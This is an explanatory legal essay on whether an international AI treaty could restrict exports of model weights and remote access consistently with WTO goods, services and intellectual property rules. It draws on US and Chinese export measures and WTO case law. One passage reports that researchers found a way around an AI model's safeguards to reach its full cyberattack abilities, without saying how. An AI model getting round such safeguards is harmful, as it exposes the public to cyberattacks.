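# Whether an International AI Treaty Could Restrict Exports of Models and Weights under Trade and Intellectual Property Law

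## What an export restriction on AI models would cover

An export restriction on AI models is a legal rule that forbids the transfer of an artificial intelligence model to another country, or allows it only under a licence. Governments have long kept such rules for weapons and for goods and know-how with military uses. The United States wrote one for AI models in January 2025, and China proposed one in October 2026. States could also agree to a common restriction by treaty, although no such treaty was in force in early December 2026. Most of the states that might sign one already have duties under the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules limit export restrictions, and under intellectual property treaties and digital trade agreements. Whether a treaty restriction would conflict with those duties depends largely on how "export" applies to sending a model abroad as a file of numbers,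 or to making it available abroad without any file leaving the country.

### Weights, open release and remote access

Current AI models consist mostly of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the model on a large amount of data and gradually adjusts the weights to improve the output. Anyone with the trained weights, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's help. Even the largest models, which have trillions of weights, are stored as files that are easy to copy and send.

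Lawmakers often identify the most powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A common threshold is 10^26 operations. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, traces this figure from a 2023 order by President Biden to the US export rule of January 2025, a California statute and now the Chinese draft.

Some developers let anyone download their models' weights. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) explains that users of such an open-weight model can run it on their own machines and adapt it to their own tasks, within the terms of the licence. They do not necessarily get the training data or an unlimited right to pass the model on. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell remote access, usually through an application programming interface (API), so that the customer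 sends a request and gets back an answer. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the leading American models were closed, while people could download the leading Chinese ones and host them anywhere. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had passed one billion downloads.

A machine tool is exported when it crosses the border, but at least four different acts could count as exporting an AI model. A firm can sell a copy of the weights to a foreign buyer, who then keeps it permanently. It can sell remote access to a foreign customer, who can use the model but doesn't receive the weights. It can publish the weights, which makes them available at home and abroad at the same time, with no particular buyer or destination. It can also let foreign officials inspect the weights, which discloses them to foreigners without a sale. These acts also differ in how far a government can reverse them, since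 a developer can cut off remote access within hours but nobody can recall the weights once someone else has a copy.

### How the United States drew the line

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, included model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. These would have been the first export controls on such weights, according to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025). Exporters would have needed a licence to send any country the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Open weights were exempt. BIS would have applied a presumption of denial to all but a short list of allied countries. The National Law Review notes that the rule also covered weights from training runs abroad if the facility relied on American AI chips.

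The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 and gave exporters until 15 May to comply, as JD Supra (2025) reported. Nobody ever had to, because BIS announced on 13 May that it would not enforce the rule. The text nevertheless stayed in the federal regulations. A year later, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress.

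In mid-November 2026, BIS released a new rule that formally rescinds the old one. It takes effect on publication in the Federal Register, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 November as the expected date. The new rule covers data centres that rent out the computing power of advanced chips to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries, which is a different sense of "remote access" from the one used above. It exempts computing power used only to recommend commercial products, services or content, as long as the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. Chip licences can still restrict the transfer of weights. Under a January 2026 rule, Commerce considers sales of one class of Nvidia chips to China case by case, and one condition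 is that cloud companies promise not to transfer model weights trained on those chips.

In June 2026 the United States began controlling access to AI models themselves, by letter. On 12 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos and Fable models or make them available to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. According to a Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), another American company had told officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards and could use their full cyberattack abilities. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos. The government published neither letter.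 Fable became available again on 1 July with extra safeguards. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned of the consequences if the United States could "turn off the switch" from one day to the next.

The letters' legal basis is weak, or at least untested. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software on a server is not an export as long as the user receives no technology or source code. Industry relied on those opinions, and BIS has left them on its website. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would have given BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown argues on Mondaq that the bill would be unnecessary if BIS already had that power. A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada has sued to have the first letter set aside. Whether remote access is an export is therefore unsettled even within one government,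 and a treaty that used the word "export" without defining it would leave every party with the same dispute.

### How China proposes to draw it

China has kept a Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export since 2001. On 16 October 2026, its Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology asked for comments on 40 proposed additions, 23 of them in AI, in their joint Announcement No. 48, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). Exporters could not send the prohibited technologies abroad and would need a licence for the restricted ones. In *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six prohibitions and 17 restrictions among the AI entries.

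The entry that matters most for a treaty covers the "core technologies" of large models: weights, source code, architecture and the like. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists three thresholds, any one of which is enough for the licence requirement:

- training with at least 10^26 operations;
- a size of at least two trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights);
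- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The tests differ greatly in how many models they would cover. ChinaTalk cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had reached 10^26 operations, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had passed two trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Part of the reason is that Chinese laboratories are short of computing power and tend to build very large models that use only a fraction of their weights for each task, so a count of operations makes the models look smaller than they are. The top-ten test is the loosest, because the draft names no ranking body and a model might qualify by ranking high for safety, training efficiency or volume of use.

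A separate set of entries depends on the training data. Developers could not export models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data" and then offered as a service, and for "important data" they would need a licence, with some exceptions. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (The Straits Times, 2026) described the data test and the size test as if a model had to meet both. The two law firms, which go through the entries one by one, list the tests separately, and their reading is probably better.

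On remote access, the ministry took the opposite position to the June letters. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that the ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. The controls therefore do not apply when a foreign customer uses a Chinese model through an API, a web page or an app, but they do apply when a company installs a restricted model on servers abroad. Jincheng Tongda & Neal conclude that a firm copying its weights to its own overseas cloud has made an export even if it keeps the intellectual property and runs everything itself, though it may qualify for an automatic licence.

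The controls are lenient toward open models. They exclude technology that is already public, through an open release or a scientific paper. A new open release of a restricted model would still need a licence, but the ministry promises to grant it automatically, in a process that would be little more than a filing. According to ChinaTalk, this gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules are final. Exporters must already fill in a form that includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be aimed at open releases.

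The ministry insists that the revision is not directed at any country, and the catalogue has no list of favoured and disfavoured destinations like the one in the American rule of 2025. The one preference, according to 谢 and 黄, is that the ministry will give more help with exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization need for joint projects. A treaty that divides the world into parties and non-parties would similarly favour its members.

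The consultation closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still describes the additions as a proposal. One part is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register any export of the listed technologies with the ministry beforehand. Such exports include licences of intellectual property and sales of a Chinese technology owner to foreigners.

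### What treaty drafts propose and what governments have agreed

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a private proposal, goes much further than any government has. It appears on the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book that argues against building superintelligent AI. The draft has fifteen articles and would set up an international agency with inspectors. It describes itself as an illustration and states that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law, but it shows what a strict treaty would require of trade.

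Article VI of the draft bars parties from selling or transferring AI chips except as the agency authorises. Transfers between parties carry a presumption of approval, but sales to non-parties carry a presumption of denial, which also covers the machines that make the chips. Advanced chips with no special use in AI would also need authorisation before going to a non-party, though parties could trade them freely with each other. Article VIII forbids parties to share banned research, including through publishing, teaching and hosting. Article IV requires a party to give the agency, on request, checkpoints of a model (copies of the weights at stages of training) and the final model. To protect owners, the agency keeps information on declared training to itself unless it finds a violation, and parties get no access to models they did not train unless the owner agrees.

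None of the draft treaty's fifteen articles covers the export of weights. The omission makes more sense given the draft's cap on training of 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American and Chinese figure. Under that cap, nobody could lawfully train a new model of the size those governments want to control unless the agency authorised an exception. But the omission leaves the weights of larger models that already exist without a rule of their own. The articles also don't settle how the treaty would relate to WTO law.

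So far, governments have agreed to talk about AI. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that a human should always control nuclear weapons, and they discussed a hotline for AI, according to *Китай предлагает ввести экспортные ограничения на ИИ-модели* (2026), an article on a Russian technology site that draws on Reuters. Axios reported that month, in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, that a continuing dialogue would follow. Neither the agreement nor the talks limit what firms in either country may build or send abroad. The Council of Europe's convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

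### The WTO and its three agreements

More than 160 members, including the United States, China and the European Union, make and enforce common trade rules through the WTO, which began work in 1995. A member that believes another has broken the rules can bring a complaint before a panel, and if it wins and the other side does not comply, it may get permission to retaliate. The rules include general exceptions for aims such as health and public morals, and security exceptions for certain measures that protect a state's essential security interests. Members can also grant a waiver, which suspends an obligation for a stated purpose and time. Three of the WTO's agreements are relevant to AI models.

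The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods. States concluded it in 1947, and its rules are now part of the agreement that founded the WTO. The most-favoured-nation rule requires each member to give every other member the best treatment it gives any country, on exports as well as imports. Another rule forbids members to ban or ration exports, though they may tax them.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, including those delivered over a network from one country to another. It also has a most-favoured-nation rule. The duties to open a market and to treat foreign suppliers no worse than domestic ones apply only in the sectors that a member has listed in its commitments, so obligations under the GATS can differ between members.

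The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) requires members to give private owners a minimum of legal protection for their copyrights, patents, trade secrets and some other rights, and to give foreigners from other member states the same protection as their own nationals. It deals mainly with what owners can stop others from doing with their property, and much less with the movement of goods or services.

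### The example clause

Testing a restriction against these agreements requires specific wording. The following provision, called the example clause, is invented, and no government has proposed it. In the clause, a "covered model" is a model trained using more than 10^26 operations.

1. No party shall transfer the weights of a covered model to a non-party or to any person there, or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so.
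2. A transfer of such weights from one party to another requires a licence from the exporting party.
3. No party shall publish the weights of a covered model or allow anyone under its jurisdiction to do so.
4. Each party shall give inspectors of the treaty body access to the weights of covered models in its territory.

The threshold is the only number that the American rule and the Chinese draft share. The clause separates parties from non-parties as the annotated draft does for chips, but replaces that draft's presumption of denial with a flat ban. It is stricter on publication than either country's approach, since the American rule exempted open weights and China plans to license new open releases automatically. It needs to be stricter because a ban on sales to non-parties would achieve little if the seller could post the same file on a public website.

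Suppose states A and B are parties to the treaty, C is not, and all three are WTO members. A firm in A has trained a covered model, and the clause affects four things the firm might do.

1. *Sale of weights.* The firm wants to sell a copy of the weights to a buyer in C. A must forbid it. For a buyer in B the firm could have applied for a licence, so C gets worse treatment than B for no other reason than that it stayed out of the treaty.
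2. *Remote access.* The firm wants to sell use of the model to customers in C and keep the weights on its servers in A. On its wording the clause leaves this free. A might forbid it anyway, on the broad view of "transfer" that the US Commerce Department took in June 2026, but A would then have trouble arguing that the treaty had obliged it to.
3. *Publication.* The firm wants to put the weights on the internet for anyone to download. A must forbid this too, and the ban hits would-be users in A and B as hard as those in C.
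4. *Inspection.* The treaty body sends inspectors, some of them perhaps nationals of B, and the firm must show them the weights. Here the clause compels a disclosure that the firm would rather avoid. The annotated draft pairs inspection with duties of confidentiality; the example clause has none, and the firm would have to look for protection in the law on trade secrets.

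## Whether WTO rules on goods and services forbid the restriction

The GATT forbids most export restrictions on goods, while the GATS appears to have no such ban for services. The answer therefore depends first on whether WTO law treats a file of weights as a good or a service. No panel has had to decide this. Members have argued since 1998 over how to classify ordinary downloaded software, and the WTO secretariat's *Trading with Intelligence* (2025) describes the question as still open. The report adds that AI models are also software, but that members had not yet discussed them in this context.

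### Goods, services or a licence

Model weights can be shipped across a border on a hard drive, which supports treating them as goods. At two bytes per weight, a model with two trillion weights takes up about four terabytes, which fits on one drive. Customs officers treat a disc or drive containing software as a good, and a 1995 WTO decision allows members to charge duty on the value of the disc alone, ignoring the software. If the drive is a good, then arguably a download of the same weights should be one too, since the buyer gets the same file and can use it in the same ways.

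Some members treat software sent electronically as a good. *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (Jose, 2026) reports that India and South Africa list software among the goods that have moved online, along with films, printed matter, video games and music. Indonesia went furthest, and in 2018 gave software sent electronically its own heading in its customs tariff, at a rate of zero. But these governments wanted to keep the option of charging import duties, and they might see the matter differently if classifying software as a good also stopped them from controlling exports. The analogy is also weaker for weights, because people bought music and books in shops before they bought them online, whereas the weights of large models have mostly been sent over networks from the start.

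Remote access to a model is easy to classify as a service, because the model runs on the firm's servers and the user never receives the weights. WTO members usually base the sectors in their GATS commitments on a 1991 United Nations product list. The list is much older than today's AI, but it has headings for data processing and other computer services, and a panel could probably place remote access under one of them.

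Downloads might also count as services. According to Jose, the European Union has long maintained that electronic transmissions can include services, which are not subject to customs duties. *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, a 2026 article in the Journal of World Trade, calls a general classification of generative AI as goods "legally and strategically untenable" and analyzes it under the GATS instead. In *China – Publications* (2009), the Appellate Body, which used to hear appeals from WTO panels, similarly read a Chinese services commitment to include music recordings delivered over the internet. These sources do not fully settle how to classify weights. A customer who downloads weights has something durable that works without the seller, and in that respect they are more like a machine than like a chatbot's answers.

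A third view treats the sale of weights as a licence of intellectual property, because the buyer pays for permission to use them, often on terms that forbid passing them on, and the file is only the means of delivery. The relevant agreement would then be TRIPS, which has no general rule against export restrictions. But boxed software also came with a licence, and customs officers still treated the box as a good. *The WTO Disciplines and Trade in Products Powered by Artificial Intelligence* argues that AI products cannot escape the existing rules through the divide between goods and services. That seems right, because the agreements on goods and services can both apply to a single measure, as the Appellate Body held in 1997 about the European Community's rules on importing and distributing bananas. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* is more pessimistic and finds the division inadequate for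 a technology that blurs it. Several governments would rather not classify electronic transmissions at all, because they consider the exercise complex and think it could be used to disguise protectionism.

A drive loaded with weights is almost certainly a good, and remote access is almost certainly a service. A download could be classed as either, though recent writers probably favor treating it as a service. This uncertainty matters less for the example clause, which bans the transfer of weights by any route. Because the ban covers drives as well as downloads, state A could not avoid the GATT by calling weights a service.

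### The moratorium on customs duties

The WTO's "e-commerce moratorium" covered only customs duties, though people sometimes cite it as if it guaranteed free trade in digital products. In 1998 ministers declared that members would "continue their current practice of not imposing customs duties on electronic transmissions", and they renewed the declaration, with two short gaps, for 28 years. Jose classes the moratorium as soft law because ministers adopted it outside the GATT, the GATS and TRIPS. No member could have brought a WTO case over a breach of it.

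The moratorium lapsed at the ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in March 2026. The United States wanted an extension of nearly five years, while Brazil and Türkiye would accept two. The US trade representative's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames those two countries for blocking a text that 164 members supported. Türkiye dropped its objection to a temporary extension in May, but a later meeting of the WTO's General Council also ended without a decision, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports. Ministers are not due to meet again until 2028, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026). Since 8 May, 23 members have had the same commitment among themselves, and 67 plan to apply a wider agreement on electronic commerce that includes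 it.

In all those years members never agreed on what an "electronic transmission" was. Some developing countries thought the promise covered only the signal, so a government could still charge duty on the film or program it carried. Another reading, found mostly in academic work, extended the promise to goods that had become digital. A mixed group of rich and developing members thought it covered everything sent over a network, including services. Members could tolerate the disagreement because a government doesn't need to classify a download if it charges no duty on it.

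The moratorium would not have helped a buyer in C even while it was in force, because it concerned customs duties and the example clause imposes a ban. The moratorium's lapse therefore gives A no new right to stop an export.

### What counts as a restriction under the GATT

If weights are goods, the main obstacle is Article XI:1 of the GATT. It forbids "prohibitions or restrictions other than duties, taxes or other charges" on the "exportation or sale for export of any product" to another member, whether made through quotas, import or export licences, or "other measures". Because the article does not cover taxes, A could in theory tax exports of weights instead of banning them. China could not easily do the same, because when it joined the WTO it gave up export taxes on all but a short list of products. A tax would also suit an AI treaty poorly, since a rich enough buyer could pay it.

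The case that best fits an AI treaty is about computer chips. In 1986 Japan promised the United States that it would stop its chipmakers from selling below cost, including in other countries. The European Community, which was not part of the deal, brought a complaint under the GATT. Japan replied that it had not restricted exports because its guidance to the companies had no legal force. The panel ruled in 1988 that Article XI:1 covers "measures" of any legal status, as reproduced in the WTO's *Article XI General Elimination of Quantitative Restrictions*. It asked whether companies had enough reason to comply and whether the system depended essentially on government action. Japan's trade ministry had made repeated requests to the companies, monitored their costs and export prices, and issued forecasts of supply and demand. The panel found that this differed from a formal system of export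 control only in form, not in substance.

Japan's position was much like A's under the example clause. It had restricted exports to keep a promise to one trading partner, and another partner that had made no such promise successfully challenged the restriction. Under the ruling, a government that pressed its AI companies not to export weights, without passing a law, would probably still breach Article XI:1 if the pressure operated as it did in Japan.

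A licence requirement is a restriction when officials are free to refuse the licence. Argentina once required importers to get approval for each import through an electronic declaration. According to Japan's trade ministry, METI, a panel found a breach because approval was a condition of importing and it was unclear which agencies could intervene and what standards they would apply. The Appellate Body upheld the ruling in January 2015. Article XI:1 uses the same words for exports. The second paragraph of the example clause therefore has its own problem, because it requires a licence for transfers between parties but sets no criteria for granting one. A party could reduce the risk by granting every application that meets published conditions. Automatic licences, which China has promised for new open releases, would be safer still, as long as the procedure caused no real delay.

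C would not need to prove lost sales. In a 1984 case on Japanese leather quotas, a panel presumed that a quantitative restriction does harm, partly because it raises transaction costs and makes investment plans uncertain. Another panel held in 1990 that a quota is a restriction whether or not it holds back trade. A's ban would therefore break the rule even if the buyer in C would have failed to raise the money for the weights.

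Article XI:2(a) contains a narrow exception for export bans that a member applies temporarily to prevent or relieve "critical shortages of foodstuffs or other products essential" to it. The example clause clearly falls outside this exception because it has no end date and a copy sent abroad takes nothing from users at home. Computing power can run short, but that would be an argument for controls on chips or data centres. The parties to an AI treaty would be restricting weights because they think them dangerous, rather than to relieve a shortage.

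### The rulings on raw materials

Modern rulings on export restrictions mostly concern metals and minerals. In 2009 the United States, the European Union and Mexico challenged Chinese duties and quotas on exports of nine raw materials, including bauxite, coke and magnesium. China defended its quota on one grade of bauxite under Article XI:2(a), arguing that its reserves would run out. In *China – Raw Materials* (2012), the Appellate Body held that a "temporary" restriction must bridge a passing need for a limited time. The quota did not qualify because it had been in place for at least a decade with no sign of when it would end. China also lost on its environmental defences, and its duties broke a commitment it had made when it joined the WTO. China reported that it had complied by the start of 2013.

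The panel in that case also found that an export licence breaches Article XI:1 if officials have open-ended discretion to refuse it. The Appellate Body set that finding aside because the complainants had not presented the claim properly. The later ruling against Argentina is therefore the safer authority on licences.

*China – Rare Earths* (2014) followed the same course. The United States, the European Union and Japan challenged China's export duties and quotas on rare earths, tungsten and molybdenum. China defended them mainly on conservation and environmental grounds, but the panel concluded that the quotas served to secure supplies for Chinese industry. After losing its appeal, China ended the quotas in January 2015 and the duties in May.

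Indonesia's case ended differently. To build up its own metals industry, Indonesia banned exports of nickel ore from January 2020 and required miners to have the ore processed domestically. When the European Union complained, Indonesia invoked the shortage exception and an exception for measures that secure compliance with other laws. The panel in *Indonesia – Raw Materials* (2022) rejected both. In December 2022 Indonesia appealed to the Appellate Body, which no longer had any members. The appeal kept the panel report from taking legal effect, and the ban stayed in place.

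These rulings make it hard to argue that Article XI:1 permits a permanent ban on exports of goods, but they are less useful for predicting what would happen to A in practice. The two Chinese disputes each took more than three years from complaint to compliance, and WTO remedies apply only to the future, so a winner gets nothing for sales already lost. Such a delay matters more for AI models than for raw materials, because steelmakers will still want bauxite after three years, while a buyer who wanted the best AI model of 2026 would have little use for it in 2029. Many restrictions also go unchallenged. A scholarly review of the first Chinese case, *China–Raw Materials*, cites a study of 21 industrial metals and minerals, which found that major producers had restricted exports of every one between 1999 and 2009. The review also notes that at least 33 countries had bans on exporting logs or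 timber in 2012, most of them decades old.

### Treating non-parties worse

The example clause would also discriminate, because it allows licensed sales of a file to B but no sales of the same file to C. The most-favoured-nation rule in GATT Article I:1 covers export rules as well as duties. A member that gives an advantage to a product "destined for" one country must extend it "immediately and unconditionally" to the like product destined for every other member.

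Requiring the buyer's country to join the treaty seems to fail the most-favoured-nation tests from two cases, even though A could reply that the treaty is open to everyone and C need only sign. The first case concerned a Belgian levy on foreign goods bought by public bodies. Belgium exempted goods from countries whose family allowance system resembled its own. Norway and Denmark complained, and in 1952 a GATT panel found the exemption inconsistent with the most-favoured-nation rule because it depended on the laws of the country of origin. In the second, *EC – Seal Products* (2014), the Appellate Body accepted that a member may attach conditions to an advantage, as long as they do not worsen the competitive position of like products from some members. Both cases concerned imports, but Article I:1 applies equally to exports.

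Article XIII has a similar rule for quantitative restrictions. Under the WTO's *Article XIII Non-discriminatory Administration of Quantitative Restrictions*, a member may not restrict exports to one member unless it similarly restricts exports of the like product to all third countries. This rule matters most when an exception excuses the restriction under Article XI, because A would still have to explain why it banned exports to C outright but licensed them to B. Treating B and C alike would remove the discrimination under both non-discrimination rules, but if A did that by banning exports to B as well, it would widen its breach of Article XI:1.

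Aaronson (2025) warns in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* that controls on the building blocks of AI, such as advanced chips, could violate the trade system's norms against discrimination. In December 2022, China opened dispute DS615 against the American chip controls of that October, citing the most-favoured-nation rule and Article XI:1, among other provisions. The United States replied that the WTO was not the place to settle questions of national security. The case has apparently not moved past consultations, the talks that must come before a panel. No panel has therefore applied Article XI:1 to an export control aimed at AI. China may have stopped at consultations because a ruling against American export controls would also have set a precedent against its own.

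### The duty to publish

GATT Article X:1 requires members to promptly publish trade laws, regulations and administrative rulings "of general application", including export restrictions, so that governments and traders can learn what they are. A treaty party that implemented the example clause by statute could easily comply. It is less clear whether the US Commerce Department complied when it sent unpublished letters to Anthropic in June 2026.

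The letters probably fall outside Article X:1. Under WTO rulings in two disputes of the late 1990s, over underwear and poultry, a member must publish a measure that affects an unidentified number of traders, but not one addressed to a particular company. The Commerce Department wrote only to Anthropic, about two of its models. A complainant could argue that the first letter affected many more people. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on AI export controls, says the letter covered re-exports and transfers within a country as well as exports. But those people were customers, and Anthropic was the only exporter that had to obey. The argument would be much stronger if a government wrote to every leading developer in the same terms, because the letters together would then work as an unpublished general rule. Even then, Article X:1 would not require the government to disclose confidential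 information if doing so would be contrary to the public interest.

Article X applies to trade in goods, but the letters also cut off remote access. For services, GATS Article III imposes a similar duty to publish measures by the time they take effect, except in emergencies. Like Article X, it covers only measures of general application.

### Whether the services agreement protects foreign customers

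The GATS covers "measures by Members affecting trade in services". *MFN and the GATS*, a commentary on the agreement's most-favoured-nation rule, stresses that this wording is broad. It covers suppliers as well as services, including suppliers that have an office abroad and those that sell across a border. Soprana, in a thesis on AI policy and trade law, concludes that any AI policy affecting trade in services falls under the agreement. The GATS would therefore apply if A forbade its firm to sell remote access to customers in C. But a measure can fall under the agreement without breaching its duties, and the main duties protect sellers.

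Article II, the most-favoured-nation rule, protects the "services and service suppliers" of other members. In the second act, the supplier is A's own firm and the people in C are its customers. A would be treating customers in C worse than customers in B, but Article II does not mention customers.

The duties in Articles XVI and XVII depend on which sectors a member has listed. Article XVI forbids certain limits on market access, such as a cap on the number of suppliers or transactions. Antigua and Barbuda, whose betting firms wanted American customers, brought *US – Gambling* (2005), in which the Appellate Body held that an American ban on remote betting amounted to a quota of zero. The same reasoning would not have helped Antigua if the United States had instead stopped its own casinos from taking bets from Antiguans, because Antigua would have had no supplier to defend. Article XVII, which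 requires equal treatment with domestic suppliers, also protects only foreign suppliers and their services. The WTO's introduction to the agreement describes both kinds of commitment as benefits for foreign services and suppliers.

The text of the *General Agreement on Trade in Services* (GATS, 1994) contains no general ban on export restrictions like the GATT's. Its Article XI deals with payments and transfers. A government can therefore generally stop its own companies from serving foreigners without breaking the agreement.

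The claim needs some qualification for business customers, because they may also sell services. Suppose a company in C builds a legal research tool on A's model and sells subscriptions to law firms in A. If A cuts off remote access for C, that company loses the model, while its rivals in A and B keep it. C could then argue that the ban affects the company's supply of services to A and treats it worse than suppliers from B, contrary to Article II. If A has listed the sector, C could add that the ban favours A's own suppliers, contrary to Article XVII. A would answer that it had regulated access to a dangerous model, not legal research. But the word "affecting" is broad, and the company's disadvantage would come directly from the ban. An argument under Article XVI would be weaker, because a footnote excludes limits on inputs from one of that article's prohibitions.

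No panel has ruled on such an argument. If it succeeded, it would protect the company's sales to customers in A but would not benefit C's hospitals, universities and ordinary users.

If investors from C controlled an AI company established in A, the GATS could count it as a supplier of C. If A had also made a full commitment for companies established in its territory, banning the company from exporting remote access might violate Article XVI by limiting a foreign supplier's output. It is unclear whether such a commitment covers sales to customers outside A. Articles II and XVII would add little to a challenge as long as A imposed the same ban on every AI company.

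### The result for sale, remote access and publication

A is most likely to breach WTO rules by blocking the sale of weights to the buyer in C. If the firm would have shipped them on a drive, A's ban almost certainly violates Article XI:1, and the better treatment of B violates Article I:1. If the buyer would have downloaded them, the result is the same as long as downloads count as goods. If they count as services, there is probably no breach, though suppliers from C may have claims. Sales to B raise a smaller problem, since a discretionary licence is also a restriction. B agreed to the licence and is unlikely to complain, but another state could, because a WTO member doesn't need a large trade interest of its own to start a case.

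A ban on remote access by customers in C would probably be lawful, though the example clause does not require one. If A imposed such a ban, it would be restricting the export of a service.

The ban on publication is harder to classify. It treats every country alike, so it does not breach the most-favoured-nation rule. C could still argue under Article XI:1 that a ban on posting the weights online prevents their "exportation", which does not require a sale. A would reply that the weights have no particular destination and that it has stopped its own residents from downloading them too. That reply is weaker because the clause still lets the firm sell the weights privately to buyers in A. Even so, a panel would have to treat a free download as a good and a rule against publishing as a restriction on exports. No ruling so far has done either, so a breach seems unlikely, though C would have an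 arguable case.

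## When health, morals or public order excuse a trade restriction

State A would probably breach the GATT by stopping the sale of weights to a buyer in C, but it might have a defence. GATT Article XX, the general exceptions, excuses measures that serve one of ten listed aims. GATS Article XIV has a shorter list for services. A would have to pass two steps under either article. It must first show that its ban serves a listed aim and is linked to that aim in the way the text requires. The ban must be "necessary" to protect health or morals, but it only has to be one "relating to" the conservation of natural resources.

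The second step comes from the opening paragraph, which lawyers call the chapeau. The text in the WTO's *Analytical Index of the GATT* prohibits "arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail" and disguised restrictions on trade. METI explains that governments may pursue aims such as conservation, but not as a pretext for protectionism. The GATS has nearly the same paragraph, and Bartels (2015) discusses the two together. A good aim is not enough to pass this step. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, counted twelve cases in which a defence failed there because of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination.

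### The aims an AI treaty could claim

Article XX(b), which covers measures to protect human life or health, is the exception that best fits an AI treaty. The parties would presumably fear that someone with the weights of a covered model could use it to shut down a hospital's computers or to help make a pathogen. A would do well to stress the danger to its own residents, whom an attacker in C could reach over the internet, because it is less certain that a state may restrict trade to protect people abroad. In *US – Shrimp* (1998), about an American import ban meant to protect sea turtles, the Appellate Body left a similar question open because the turtles also migrated through American waters.

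WTO panels define public morals as a community's standards of right and wrong, and they let each member apply its own values. *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies* (2021), a book chapter on trade sanctions over the misuse of AI, argues that public morals could justify export barriers, for instance to stop a state's citizens from helping with surveillance abroad. Following *EC – Seal Products*, a panel would check that the concern exists in that society and is considered a moral one there. According to the chapter, concerns about fundamental rights or national security should pass easily. But it assumes without argument that the sanctions would meet the necessity test and the opening paragraph, which are harder to satisfy. It also deals with states that abuse AI, whereas C may only have declined to join a treaty. A would struggle to argue that selling the weights is immoral while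 it licenses sales to B.

Only the GATS has a public order exception, so A could not invoke it for a drive full of weights. A footnote in the WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization* limits the exception to a "genuine and sufficiently serious threat" to a fundamental interest of society. A model that could disable a power grid would presumably meet that standard, if A could prove the capability. Since the GATS gives foreign customers little protection, A would need the exception mainly for restrictions on suppliers, such as the company in C that sells legal research to customers in A.

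The GATS also excuses measures that are necessary to enforce safety laws, if those laws themselves comply with the agreement. The export ban cannot serve as the safety law, so A would need a separate one, perhaps on how firms must store weights, and would have to show that exports would defeat it.

### How panels decide what is necessary

A panel first considers how important the aim is. It then weighs how much the measure contributes to that aim against how much it restricts trade. If the measure looks necessary so far, the panel compares it with less restrictive alternatives.

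In *US – Gambling*, the United States defended its ban on remote betting as protection against money laundering, fraud, compulsive gambling and betting by children. The panel agreed that these interests were vital, and the Appellate Body upheld its finding that they fell within public morals or public order. The panel also held that the United States could not call the ban necessary without first accepting Antigua's invitation to negotiate. The Appellate Body reversed that holding because talks whose outcome is unknown cannot be compared with a ban.

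The ruling also divided the burden of proof. The defending state must make an initial case from evidence, but it does not have to list every milder measure and explain why each falls short. The complainant must name an alternative. The defending state must then show that this alternative would not achieve the state's chosen level of protection or is not reasonably available, for instance because of prohibitive cost or serious technical difficulty.

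The United States needed evidence about remote betting specifically. The panel accepted that such betting is fast, almost anonymous and easy to set up, which made fraud and underage gambling harder to control. It did not accept the argument about organised crime, because the United States had no concrete evidence that remote betting was especially vulnerable to it. A would likewise have to show that transferring weights is dangerous, not just that AI in general is.

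*Brazil – Retreaded Tyres* (2007) concerned a more indirect risk. Retreaded tyres are used tyres with a new tread, and they wear out sooner than new ones. Brazil banned their import because discarded tyres catch fire and breed mosquitoes that carry dengue and malaria. The European Communities objected that nobody had calculated how much waste the ban prevented. The Appellate Body did not require a figure. It held that because a ban is a very severe restriction, it must make a "material contribution" to its aim, but that a state can show this by reasoning from hypotheses tested against evidence. The results of some measures, such as those against climate change, become visible only with time.

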